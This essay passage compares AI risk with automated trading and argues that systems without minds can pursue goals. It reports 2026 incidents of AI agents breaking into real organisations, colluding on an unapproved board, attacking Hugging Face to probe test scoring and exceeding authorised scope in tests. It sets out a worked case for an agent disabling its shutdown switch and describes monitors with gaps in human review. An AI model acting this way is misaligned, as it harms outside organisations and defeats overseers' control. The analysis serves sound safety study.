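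A trading halt works best when prices have fallen for lack of buyers rather than on bad news, because buyers who see that a price is absurdly low need only a little time to place their orders. In March 2020 investors were reacting to the pandemic, which a 15-minute halt could not change, but the halts did give them time to find cash and read the news.

Trading halts can also cause the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China's exchanges paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed for the day after a fall of 7%. As prices approached a limit, investors had a reason to sell while they still could. The two thresholds were so close together that investors treated the short pause as a warning to sell, and on 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening. In the US in August 2015, different shares were halted at different times, so investors could not reliably calculate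 what funds holding those shares were worth.

Pre-trade limits act earlier than circuit breakers, blocking orders before they reach the exchange. A broker's computer can reject an order that is too large, duplicates another or would take the firm past its financial limit. If Knight had connected its account limit to its order system, trading would have stopped long before the loss reached $460 million.

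Blocked orders rarely make the news, so the evidence that these limits work comes mainly from partial failures. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in pieces and had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order. The limits prevented most of the error, but limits offer little protection if a person in a hurry can click past them, and this trader had been able to dismiss the warnings on his screen.

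### Trading programs that learn

The programs of 1987 and 2010 followed rules that people had written. Some newer programs use reinforcement learning, which AI companies also use to train their models. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied what such programs might learn in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025).

In their simulated market, several traders know something about what an asset is really worth. If one buys heavily, the price rises towards that value and everyone's profit shrinks. They would earn more if they all bought less, but each could gain by secretly buying more while the others held back. Human traders might solve this by forming a cartel, which is illegal.

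Each simulated trader uses a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate *Q* of the long-run profit from each action in each situation, and after every trade it updates the estimate by the formula

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best *Q* in the next situation).

The learning rate *α* sets how much one result changes the estimate, and *ρ* is the weight given to future profit. For example, if *α* is 0.1, *ρ* is 0.95, the trade earns 20, and the old estimate and the best next estimate are both 100, the new estimate is 101.5. The programs usually choose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes try others at random. Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave them no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate.

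The programs still learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. When other traders did little random trading, the programs could detect from the price that one of them had traded aggressively. They learned to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to abandon cautious trading.

When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this, but the programs still ended up cooperating because of a flaw in how they learned. When an aggressive trade lost money by bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of that trade's profit and rarely tried it again, so it never learned that the trade was profitable on average. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity". The programs all profited from this mistake because they all made it. In both cases the market became less liquid, and prices reflected less of what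 the traders knew.

Simulated programs can practise for millions of rounds in a market that never changes, whereas real markets change constantly and attract new competitors. Some evidence from outside finance suggests that the effect could still occur in real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, though the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software.

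Competition law would have difficulty with trading programs that learn to collude, because prosecutors in a United States price-fixing case usually have to prove an agreement, and programs that never communicate may not have made one. Regulators could compare markets before and after several firms adopt learning programs. If spreads widen even though the number of competitors stays the same, collusion is a possible reason.

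In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models could learn that they profit from market stress, and then act to make stress more likely without anyone at the firm intending it. In its November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, listed the risk of many firms acting alike among the main dangers of AI. Firms that use the same few models and data could all sell at the same time, as the portfolio insurers did.

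These are warnings about what could happen, and neither body identified a crash caused by learning programs. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI, so such a crash would be hard to identify at present. A year earlier, the International Monetary Fund had suggested that exchanges review their circuit breakers with AI trading in mind. That is sensible, because a trading halt works even if no one knows why the programs are selling.

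### Which uses of AI lack a halt

The 1987 and 2010 crashes had a different mechanism from the Knight Capital failure. In both crashes, many traders reacted to the same changes in prices or trading volumes, and their trades amplified those changes. At Knight Capital, a single program repeated an error faster than people could diagnose it, and nothing limited the total size of its trades.

Any AI agent that can take many actions without approval could cause an accident like Knight's. A feedback loop also requires many agents to react in the same way, which is more likely if they rely on a few companies' models. But an agent that can read the news and judge that a price is absurdly low might buy when older programs would have sold, which would lower *g*.

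Limits are also harder to set for AI agents than for trading programs. A broker can check whether an order is too large because every order has a price and a quantity. There is no equally simple way to check whether an e-mail, a change to a program or a diagnosis is acceptable. A company could limit how much money an agent spends or how many files it deletes, but a single action within those limits might still do great harm.

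The most important difference between automated trading and other uses of AI is that people can stop a failure in the markets and partly undo it. Exchanges can halt all trading at once, and they cancelled the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash. Few other uses of AI offer both protections.

| Use of AI | Can one body stop all the systems? | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading on a single exchange | Yes | Partly, by cancelling trades |
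| Buying goods for companies over the internet | No | Often, by returning goods or paying compensation |
| Sending cryptocurrency | Usually not | Seldom |
| Attacking or defending computer networks | No | Not if attackers have stolen secrets |
| Choosing drug doses in a hospital | Yes, within the hospital | Not if a patient dies |
| Selecting military targets | Each side can stop only its own | No |

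A halt isn't enough by itself. The hospital can switch the system off in seconds, but it may not notice for weeks that the doses are wrong. Cyber operations and military targeting lack both protections, and rivals have a reason not to stop first. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that companies that let agents work on the open internet are in a similar position.

Financial safeguards mostly came after failures. Exchanges could learn this way because the losses were mainly money, a central bank could lend to the surviving firms, and the market reopened the next morning. This approach is much less suitable for uses of AI in which the first serious failure could kill people. Those uses need strict limits on what the system can do without a person's approval, and a way to stop it that has been tested before anyone relies on the system.

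If automated trading is a good precedent, AI accidents will end sooner and do less harm where one body can stop all the systems involved. Investigators could check this by recording, for each serious incident, how long the harm continued after someone first noticed it and how much of it people later undid. The precedent is a poor guide if incidents last just as long where one body has this power, for example because AI agents evade the shutdown or because nobody dares to order it.

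## The argument that a system without a mind poses little risk

Some critics think the fear of losing control of AI comes from a misunderstanding of computers. They say a computer has no consciousness, desires or understanding, so it cannot decide to turn against anyone. If they are right, AI agents could still malfunction, as Knight Capital's trading program did, and criminals could still misuse them, but nobody would need to prepare for a system that works against its operators.

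### Searle, Andreessen and Floridi

The philosopher John Searle gave a well-known version of this argument in 2014, when he reviewed *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom had warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes Searle's reply that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every person they saw, but he argued that computers could never set out to do this by themselves, because malice has to be real to move anyone to act, and it cannot be real without consciousness.

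Searle took the same view of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his view, Kasparov knew that he was playing chess and could see when a knight threatened his queen, but Deep Blue knew nothing and so did not literally play chess.

The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains the distinction behind this argument. Mountains exist whatever people think, but money exists only because people treat it as money. Searle grouped computation with money because the currents in a chip, which flow whether or not anyone is watching, count as adding two numbers only when a conscious person interprets them that way.

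Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, argued in a 2023 essay on the firm's website that people own and control AI like any other technology. AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his view that it is "a profound category error" to think AI will decide to kill humanity, because it did not evolve to fight for survival as animals did. According to Fortune (2023), he also wrote that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

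The philosopher Luciano Floridi agrees that machines have no mental life, but he thinks people are the real problem, because they may design or use the machines badly. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), he compares progress in computing to climbing a tree, which is not a step towards the moon. Some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote that programs had made no progress on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took one model, GPT-4.5, for the human 73% of the time. Floridi could answer that the model imitates understanding without having it.

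The argument that these writers broadly share has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine could try to take power from people only if it had motives of its own.
2. Only something with a mind has motives.
3. Computers do not have minds.
4. Therefore no computer will try to take power from people.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. But the argument doesn't show that AI poses little risk, and neither Searle nor Floridi says that it does. Showing that would require the further premise that machines do serious harm only when they intend to.

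### Consciousness, goals and the capacity to act

People who say that a computer has no mind may mean that it has no experiences, that it has no goals, or that it cannot really act. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists similar objections separately: that AI can't be conscious, that drives such as self-preservation don't appear unless someone programs them in, and that AI can't hurt anyone without a body. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true when the others are false.

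| Example | Is it conscious? | Does it work towards a result? | Can it affect the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who is awake but completely paralysed | Yes | Yes, in thought | Hardly at all |
| An atomic bomb | No | No | Yes |
| A thermostat | Almost certainly not | Yes, a set temperature | Yes, by switching on the heating |
| A chess program | Probably not | Yes, a win | Only by choosing moves |
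| An AI agent with access to a bank account | Nobody knows, though many doubt it | Yes, at least during a task | Yes |

The capacity to act is the easiest of these to settle. Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and an AI agent that sends e-mails and runs programs has some of this capacity. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, also accepts that machines can act. He puts the intelligence of current and foreseeable technology at zero, the same as an abacus, but says that machines can now act successfully without intelligence. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI systems as solving problems and shaping outcomes without understanding or intention.

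In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi wrote that digital systems cannot think or know, and that the pressing question is what their surroundings enable them to achieve. His favourite example is the industrial robot, which builds cars well because manufacturers design the factory around it. The internet already suits software in the same way. An AI agent can read documents, hire people and move money there without a robotic arm, so Floridi's own observation is a reason to expect mindless systems to become more effective.

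Whether a system without a mind can have goals is harder to settle, because the word "goal" has two meanings. A goal can be something a person consciously wants. In a weaker sense, a system has a goal if it tends to bring about a certain result and changes its behaviour when something gets in the way. William James contrasted behaviour with and without this kind of adjustment in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn towards a magnet just press against a card placed in between, while Romeo climbs over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

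William James thought that the ability to find another route to an end when the first is blocked was the mark of a mind. Some computers do this all the time, so either they have minds or something without a mind can pursue an end. Either conclusion undermines the no-mind argument, which seems convincing only because it shifts between two meanings of "motive": feeling a desire and pursuing an end. Plausibly, only conscious beings feel desires, but a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything if it works persistently towards control of a power grid and finds a new method whenever engineers block the last one.

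### How a chess program pursues a goal

A simple chess program lists its legal moves and the opponent's possible replies to each. It scores every position that could result, for example by counting a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9. Then it makes the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible:

best move = the *m* with the highest value of min *V*(*m*, *r*),

where *V*(*m*, *r*) is the program's score after move *m* and reply *r*, and min means the lowest score over all replies.

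Suppose a chess program can take a pawn with its queen, but its opponent can then take the queen. The capture would gain 1 point and lose 9, for a total of −8. If a quiet move would leave the score at 0, the program plays that instead. When the opponent blocks one attack, the program searches again and often finds another. Predicting that it will avoid losing its queen doesn't require deciding whether it is conscious.

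MIRI's essay imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue controls a knight that could crush them. This person needs to know which outcomes Deep Blue's moves tend to produce and how good it is at producing them. Their chances of survival don't depend on whether it "literally" plays chess. Deep Blue's programmers did not choose its moves, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov, although Searle could rightly say that the goal belongs to them because they chose the scoring.

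A program can also acquire goals that nobody chose. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and the results of its games. It learned to protect its queen without being told that queens were valuable, because a player with a queen wins more often. Tomašev and colleagues estimated from AlphaZero's games in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) that a queen was worth about nine and a half pawns. Protecting the queen is what researchers call an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps to achieve another.

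Searle would reply that a simulation is not the real thing. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, he wrote, whereas an artificial heart does. The distinction is sound, but it supports his critics, because an AI agent with access to a bank account makes real payments rather than simulating them. An artificial heart also doesn't have to copy everything a natural one does. Ned O'Gorman points out in The Hedgehog Review that it may never skip a beat in a moment of terror. It copies only the function that keeps the patient alive, and an AI agent may likewise copy the part of human thought that chooses effective actions and leave out the experience.

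A chess program is no danger to its owner. It does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it only chooses moves in a chess game, and its power supply is not part of the game. An AI agent is different because its task may involve computers, money and people, including the people who can switch it off.

### Does consciousness make AI more dangerous?

Bostrom did not claim that a dangerous machine must be conscious. As MIRI notes, he wrote that his definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the system is conscious, a point Searle's review does not mention. The machine that worries Bostrom is extremely good at planning and at working out how the world behaves, and its plans lead it to treat people as obstacles or raw material.

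Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replies to Searle that the danger lies in what a machine does. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, even though a car has no malice. Hibbard also describes ways an advanced system could go wrong without malice. It could fool itself about what it observes, or modify the people whose approval it is supposed to earn. For example, a system that learns from users' ratings might get better ratings more easily by making users less critical than by improving its answers. Hibbard is less fair when he attacks Searle for saying that inner processes matter and behaviour doesn't, because in that passage Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, where inner processes do matter.

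*AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone analyses a program and finds that it will destroy the human race, then learns that the program will also be conscious when it runs. Russell says this should not change the prediction at all. VanRullen also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that a system's capabilities and intentions matter most and that consciousness may not matter. Intentions are important because a very capable system that reliably did what people wanted would be much less of a threat.

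Russell's example assumes that you can already tell what the program will do. Nobody can work this out from the code of current AI, so consciousness might still be useful evidence about behaviour. VanRullen takes up this possibility and distinguishes intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, from consciousness, which is what it feels like to be something. If a magic wand made an existing AI system conscious but left its abilities unchanged, the system would be no better at destroying humanity than before. VanRullen concludes that the risk depends on intelligence and that consciousness adds nothing to it directly.

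However, VanRullen thinks consciousness could affect the risk indirectly. It might lower the risk, because a conscious system could share people's feelings and so be reluctant to hurt them. At least two companies say they want to build conscious AI partly for this reason. VanRullen calls this outcome conceivable but not certain, and notes the obvious objection that humans are conscious and still produced nuclear weapons.

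Consciousness might instead be linked to higher risk, if some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning, are impossible without it. Companies that wanted those abilities would then have to build conscious systems, whether or not they realised it. VanRullen calls this hypothesis "conscious supremacy", by analogy with "quantum supremacy", which refers to tasks that quantum computers are expected to do far better than ordinary ones.

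The same hypothesis offers the best defence of Searle. If a machine needs consciousness to become dangerously capable, and computers can never be conscious, then computers will never become dangerously capable. This argument avoids the confusion about motives, but it depends on AI progress stopping at some point, and its supporters should say which ability will remain out of reach. Philosophers also haven't settled whether computers can ever be conscious. Pietarinen's *What your computer still can't know* defends Searle's review against a published refutation by Selmer Bringsjord.

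Most questions about AI safety don't depend on whether AI is conscious. As MIRI remarks, hikers can predict what a bear is likely to do without knowing whether the bear is conscious. Consciousness would still matter a great deal for how people ought to treat AI, and VanRullen warns that a harmless system could become a threat if it were conscious and people mistreated it.

### Harm from machines without minds

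The writer Nicholas Carr argued on the essay website Edge that much of AI's power comes from its mindlessness, since a computer calculates without fatigue, doubt or distraction. He thought this became dangerous once people let machines act by themselves, because a machine cannot question its actions or understand its situation. His example was Knight Capital, whose software went on making unwanted trades for 45 minutes. The lack of a mind helped to cause the harm, since a clerk placing the same orders by hand would have asked a supervisor about them long before the loss reached millions of dollars.

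The claim that a system without a mind can do little harm is false, because power looms, atomic bombs and the trading programs that sold automatically in the 1987 stock market crash all did great harm, and none of them had a mind.

These precedents do not show that a mindless system would seek power. The looms and bombs worked as their owners intended, and Knight's trading program malfunctioned but did not resist the people who tried to stop it. Carr did not expect a robot uprising. He thought machines would keep following their programmers' instructions, even when those instructions were wrong.

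The simulated trading programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied come a little closer, because they learned to punish aggressive competitors without being programmed to, but they could only trade.

Smallpox is a better example of dangerous behaviour without a mind or a human plan. By common estimates, it killed at least 300 million people in the 20th century. Variants that spread well left more copies, so over many generations the virus came to behave as if it were trying to spread, although it wanted nothing. Andreessen is right that AI has no such evolutionary history, but training also selects for behaviour by strengthening whatever earns reward. Developers choose the reward, which gives them far more influence than anyone had over smallpox, but they don't choose every behaviour that earns it.

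### Why a mindless system might seek power

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a stronger objection than Searle's, because it does not depend on consciousness. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he accepts that machines can have purposes, which he explains as control guided by the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state. But he denies that intelligence brings a desire for dominance. People often want to dominate their rivals because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. A machine could be brilliant at solving problems without any such desire.

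Bostrom answers that power is useful for almost any goal, as a queen is useful for winning at chess. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a task if it keeps running, and a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it could disable the switch, and the effort reduced its chance of finishing from 90% to 88%, its overall chance would rise to 88%. An agent that compared only the chances of success would therefore disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death.

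The example assumes that the agent knows about the switch, can disable it, and has learned nothing in training that discourages doing so, such as a rule that the switch is off limits. Today's AI agents also do not choose actions by calculating a single number, the way a chess program does. Instrumental goals are therefore a reason to expect trouble from capable agents, but they don't show how often it will happen.

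Russell adds that a system can do damage through anything its designers forgot to include in its objective. If the objective depends on only some of the things the system can influence, it will often push the others to extremes. A program that runs a dam to earn as much as possible from electricity will hold back water while prices are low and release as much as it profitably can when they rise. If its objective leaves out the river below the dam, the program may leave the river nearly dry in the morning and dangerously high by evening.

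Pinker thinks such scenarios refute themselves. He doubts that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, or that an AI brilliant enough to take over would misunderstand a simple instruction. His point about testing has some force, since a dam operator would probably notice what was happening to the river. His point about misunderstanding is weaker, because he confuses what a system knows with what it pursues, even though he relies on that distinction elsewhere. A swindler understands what the victim wants but pursues something else. An AI agent could likewise predict that its operators would object to an action and take it anyway, if training had rewarded results more consistently than obedience.

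Pinker also wrote that without human cooperation an AI would be as helpless as a brain in a vat. People have since provided such cooperation by giving AI agents passwords, payment cards and permission to run programs.

### What remains of the no-mind argument

The critics are right that people should not assume AI will hate them, resent its work or want freedom. Films give machines these feelings because audiences recognise them, but being good at mathematics or programming does not imply any of them. Someone who predicts an AI takeover has to explain which goal the system would pursue, how its training would produce that goal, and why its developers would fail to notice or correct it, because being much cleverer than people does not settle any of these questions.

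Floridi is also right that people remain responsible. A company that chooses to connect an agent to the internet can't blame the agent for what follows. But Andreessen's claim that people control AI needs separate evidence, because a system without a mind can still be outside anyone's control, like a lorry rolling downhill with nobody in the cab.

The remaining argument is therefore that today's systems pursue the tasks people give them and little else. This may be true of one model but not the next, so developers have to keep checking it. Most experts already seem to argue about factual questions like this one. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human survival. The two sides disagreed mainly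 about causes and predictions, whereas definitions and values mattered more in arguments about AI companions. The method could miss some disputes about words such as "goal", because speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems without permission. The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which began during a test of their cyber abilities. A brief independent investigation, published by METR in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

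Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These events have two rival explanations. One is that the main fault lay with the people who set up the tests, which Anthropic described as misconfigured. If a company tells a model to break into a practice network and accidentally leaves a route to a real one, the model may attack a stranger while doing just what it was told. This would be an accident similar to Knight Capital's, and better isolation would prevent most repetitions. This explanation is consistent with Searle's argument.

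The other explanation is that the agents were pursuing a goal in ways their operators had not intended. METR judged that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Knight's program repeated one action until somebody stopped it, whereas OpenAI's agents shared information and worked together on something nobody had asked them to do. Investigators can read what such agents wrote while they worked, which they couldn't do with a trading program, although a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted.

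Both explanations can be true of the same incident. A gap in a barrier explains how agents got out, but not why they looked for a way out. An agent that wants, in the thin sense, to do well in a test is also very different from one that seeks power. METR's finding concerns how a single test was scored, so it supports the view that mindless systems can pursue goals against their operators' wishes, but gives little support to the idea that these agents were trying to gain lasting control of anything.

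A simulation can help to separate the explanations, because nobody outside it gets hurt and the testers know exactly where its limits are. The UK's AI Security Institute used one to test an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. A misplaced connection to the real internet cannot explain these results. However, the model might have recognised the simulation and treated everything in it as a permitted target, so the rate in real use could be lower.

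Developers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. If agents stay within their limits once the instructions state them clearly, careless preparation probably explains most of the incidents. If they keep looking for ways around clear limits, and do so more often when this would improve their score, the agents' goals are the better explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. If the limits were clear in those tests, the result is evidence for the second explanation.

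## What the precedents share, where they differ, and how AI compares

AI resembles several earlier technologies. The table compares AI in late 2026 with each of them. It lists gene splicing and encryption separately because they had little in common beyond the alarm they caused.

| Technology | Mechanism of harm | Who bore it | Speed | Reversible? | Warning beforehand | Who controlled it | Point of control |
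|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning, weaving and threshing machines | Cheap machine work undercut hand work | Spinners, hand weavers, farm labourers | Decades | Later generations recovered | Years of experimental machines | Mill owners and farmers | Mills and farms |
| Electric motors, telephone exchanges, tractors | Machines took over whole tasks | Telephone operators, above all older ones | Decades nationally, minutes in one town | Seldom for the operators | Years, from company plans | AT&T, manufacturers, farmers | The exchange or factory |
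| Steam and electricity between great powers | Uneven adoption shifted economic and military strength | Slow adopters, such as Russia in 1914 | Decades | Yes, if a country caught up | Visible, but experts misjudged it | Many firms and governments | No single point |
| Building the atomic bomb | Designers could overlook a reaction | Islanders and a fishing crew near Castle Bravo | Seconds | No | Calculations, one of them wrong | The US government | Uranium, plutonium and the decision to test |
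| Nuclear weapons between states | Rivalry or a false alarm could start a war | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; since 1945 everyone has shared the risk | Minutes to hours | Arsenals yes, deaths no | Repeated near misses | A few governments | Uranium, plutonium and missiles |
| Gene splicing | Altered microbes might have spread disease | Nobody, as far as anyone has documented | Unknown | Experiments yes, an epidemic no | Scientists spoke up before any accident | Researchers and their funders | Grants and laboratories |
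| Encryption software | Criminals and hostile states could hide messages | Victims of crime; users of weakened software | Years | No | Officials objected early | Governments, then anyone with a copy | Before publication |
| Automated trading | Programs amplified one another's sales or repeated an error | Investors and trading firms | Minutes to hours | Partly | Some, mostly ignored | Funds, brokers and exchanges | The exchange and the broker's order system |
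| AI in late 2026 | Several of the above, plus agents that exceed their limits | Possibly young office workers; companies whose systems agents entered | Minutes to decades, depending on the use | Often for closed models, not for published ones | Public warnings and real incidents | A few companies; anyone, for published models | Chips, data centres and the decision to publish |

### Patterns and their exceptions

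In most of these cases, the early losses fell on people who could have been identified in advance, while millions of customers shared the gains. A government that knows which occupation is next can afford to help, because it can pay for retraining or early pensions there without supporting everybody. Nuclear war is the exception, since it would kill people in countries that never wanted a bomb. AI could do both kinds of harm. Job losses would probably be concentrated in particular occupations, but a loss of control could hurt anyone and might leave nobody better off who could compensate those harmed.

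The people who controlled a technology seldom suffered the first losses. Mill owners did not lose wages, and AT&T's managers did not lose their jobs. Knight Capital is the clear exception, because its own faulty program nearly ruined it. Owners who expect to bear the losses from an accident have a good reason to prevent it, but AI companies can expect to bear only some of them. The July attack delayed OpenAI's training by weeks, but the systems its agents broke into belonged to someone else.

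Safeguards also tended to follow harm. The hotline between Washington and Moscow came after the Cuban missile crisis, and circuit breakers came after the crash of 1987. Gene splicing is the exception, because the scientists who foresaw the danger could pause their own work without giving up much.

Governments had the most success controlling technologies that depended on something physical and scarce, such as uranium, and the least with encryption software. Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion in his study for RAND, but he also describes an exception, which shows that physical requirements help only if somebody monitors them and is willing to act. Editing the genes of a human embryo requires a laboratory and prospective parents, which a government can regulate. Yet in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese rules. Other researchers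 knew what he was doing and did not stop him.

Chips are the obvious bottleneck for AI, but limiting one use of them can shift the work elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, so by these figures the total shrank by only about 2%. A government that wanted to slow AI research in general would therefore have to limit total computing power rather than restrict a single model.

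Eight cases, chosen partly because they are famous, cannot establish laws of history. The most reliable pattern among them is the one about bottlenecks, because inspectors can count or withhold a scarce object but not an idea, and that explanation doesn't depend on the number of cases.

### Copying, acting and thinking

People who think the past is a poor guide to AI often say that AI can be copied, can act on its own and can replace thinking in general, none of which is entirely new. Copies of the encryption program PGP spread in 1991, but they could only scramble messages, whereas a copy of an AI agent can do a job. A telephone company had to train every operator, but a developer can train one agent and run as many copies as its chips allow. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's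 role in building AI surging?* If copying matters as much as people claim, the amount of work agents do should rise with the supply of chips, even where skilled staff remain scarce.

Copies of an AI system also share its faults. Suppose 100 hospitals use 100 unrelated diagnostic programs, each with a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. On average, one hospital a year has a fault, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If every hospital uses a copy of the same program, the average is unchanged, but each year there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. The portfolio insurers of 1987 had a similar weakness, since their separate programs followed much the same rule.

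Trading programs acted without approval long before AI agents did, but they could only buy and sell. An agent can use almost any tool a person can use through a computer, so its owner has far more to supervise. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks all its agents' actions before they take effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. If it caught 99% of the actions it should have blocked, about 200 got through. Mint also reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them. Human supervision at this scale depends mostly on how well software chooses those 50.

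The claim about thinking matters most for employment. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that earlier tools such as writing stored or transmitted people's thoughts but left the reasoning to them, and that AI agents are the first to offer a substitute for the reasoning itself. "First" is too strong, because pocket calculators and portfolio insurance also replaced some human reasoning, though only in narrow fields. AI agents are new in the range of subjects they cover, which could leave displaced workers with fewer new kinds of work to move into.

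That range is still limited, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's research agents produce. If AI becomes a general substitute for thinking, new occupations should employ few people from the start. The telephone operators will remain a useful precedent if companies instead keep hiring people for new kinds of office work.

### AI that helps to build its successors

Machine tools made better machine tools, and engineers have long designed computer chips on computers, but people still had to think of each improvement. AI companies now say their models do a growing part of this work. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

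The table gives the two companies' main figures. In Anthropic's automation index, "leads" means that its model Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the index and the problems Anthropic acknowledges with such measurements.

| Measure | Reported figure | Main reservation |
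|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026; low single digits before February 2025 | Much of the code may be routine |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Extra output with AI, as 130 Anthropic research staff estimated it | 4 times as much (median) | Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
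| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025; 52 times in April 2026 | The exercise has a fixed goal and a clear score |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026; under 1% in February | No standard method, and AI helped to rate the work |
| Agents' working time at OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Hours of work are not results |

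Anthropic's most impressive example is a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of this gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

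OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1-workday figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. The writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while the company says success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, so small changes in those rates deserve little weight.

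People still choose what to work on, and that may be the part of research that matters. Anthropic argues that AI seldom advances through sudden insights, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company also tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments that it selected because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because of how the moments were selected, the results show improvement between models but don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

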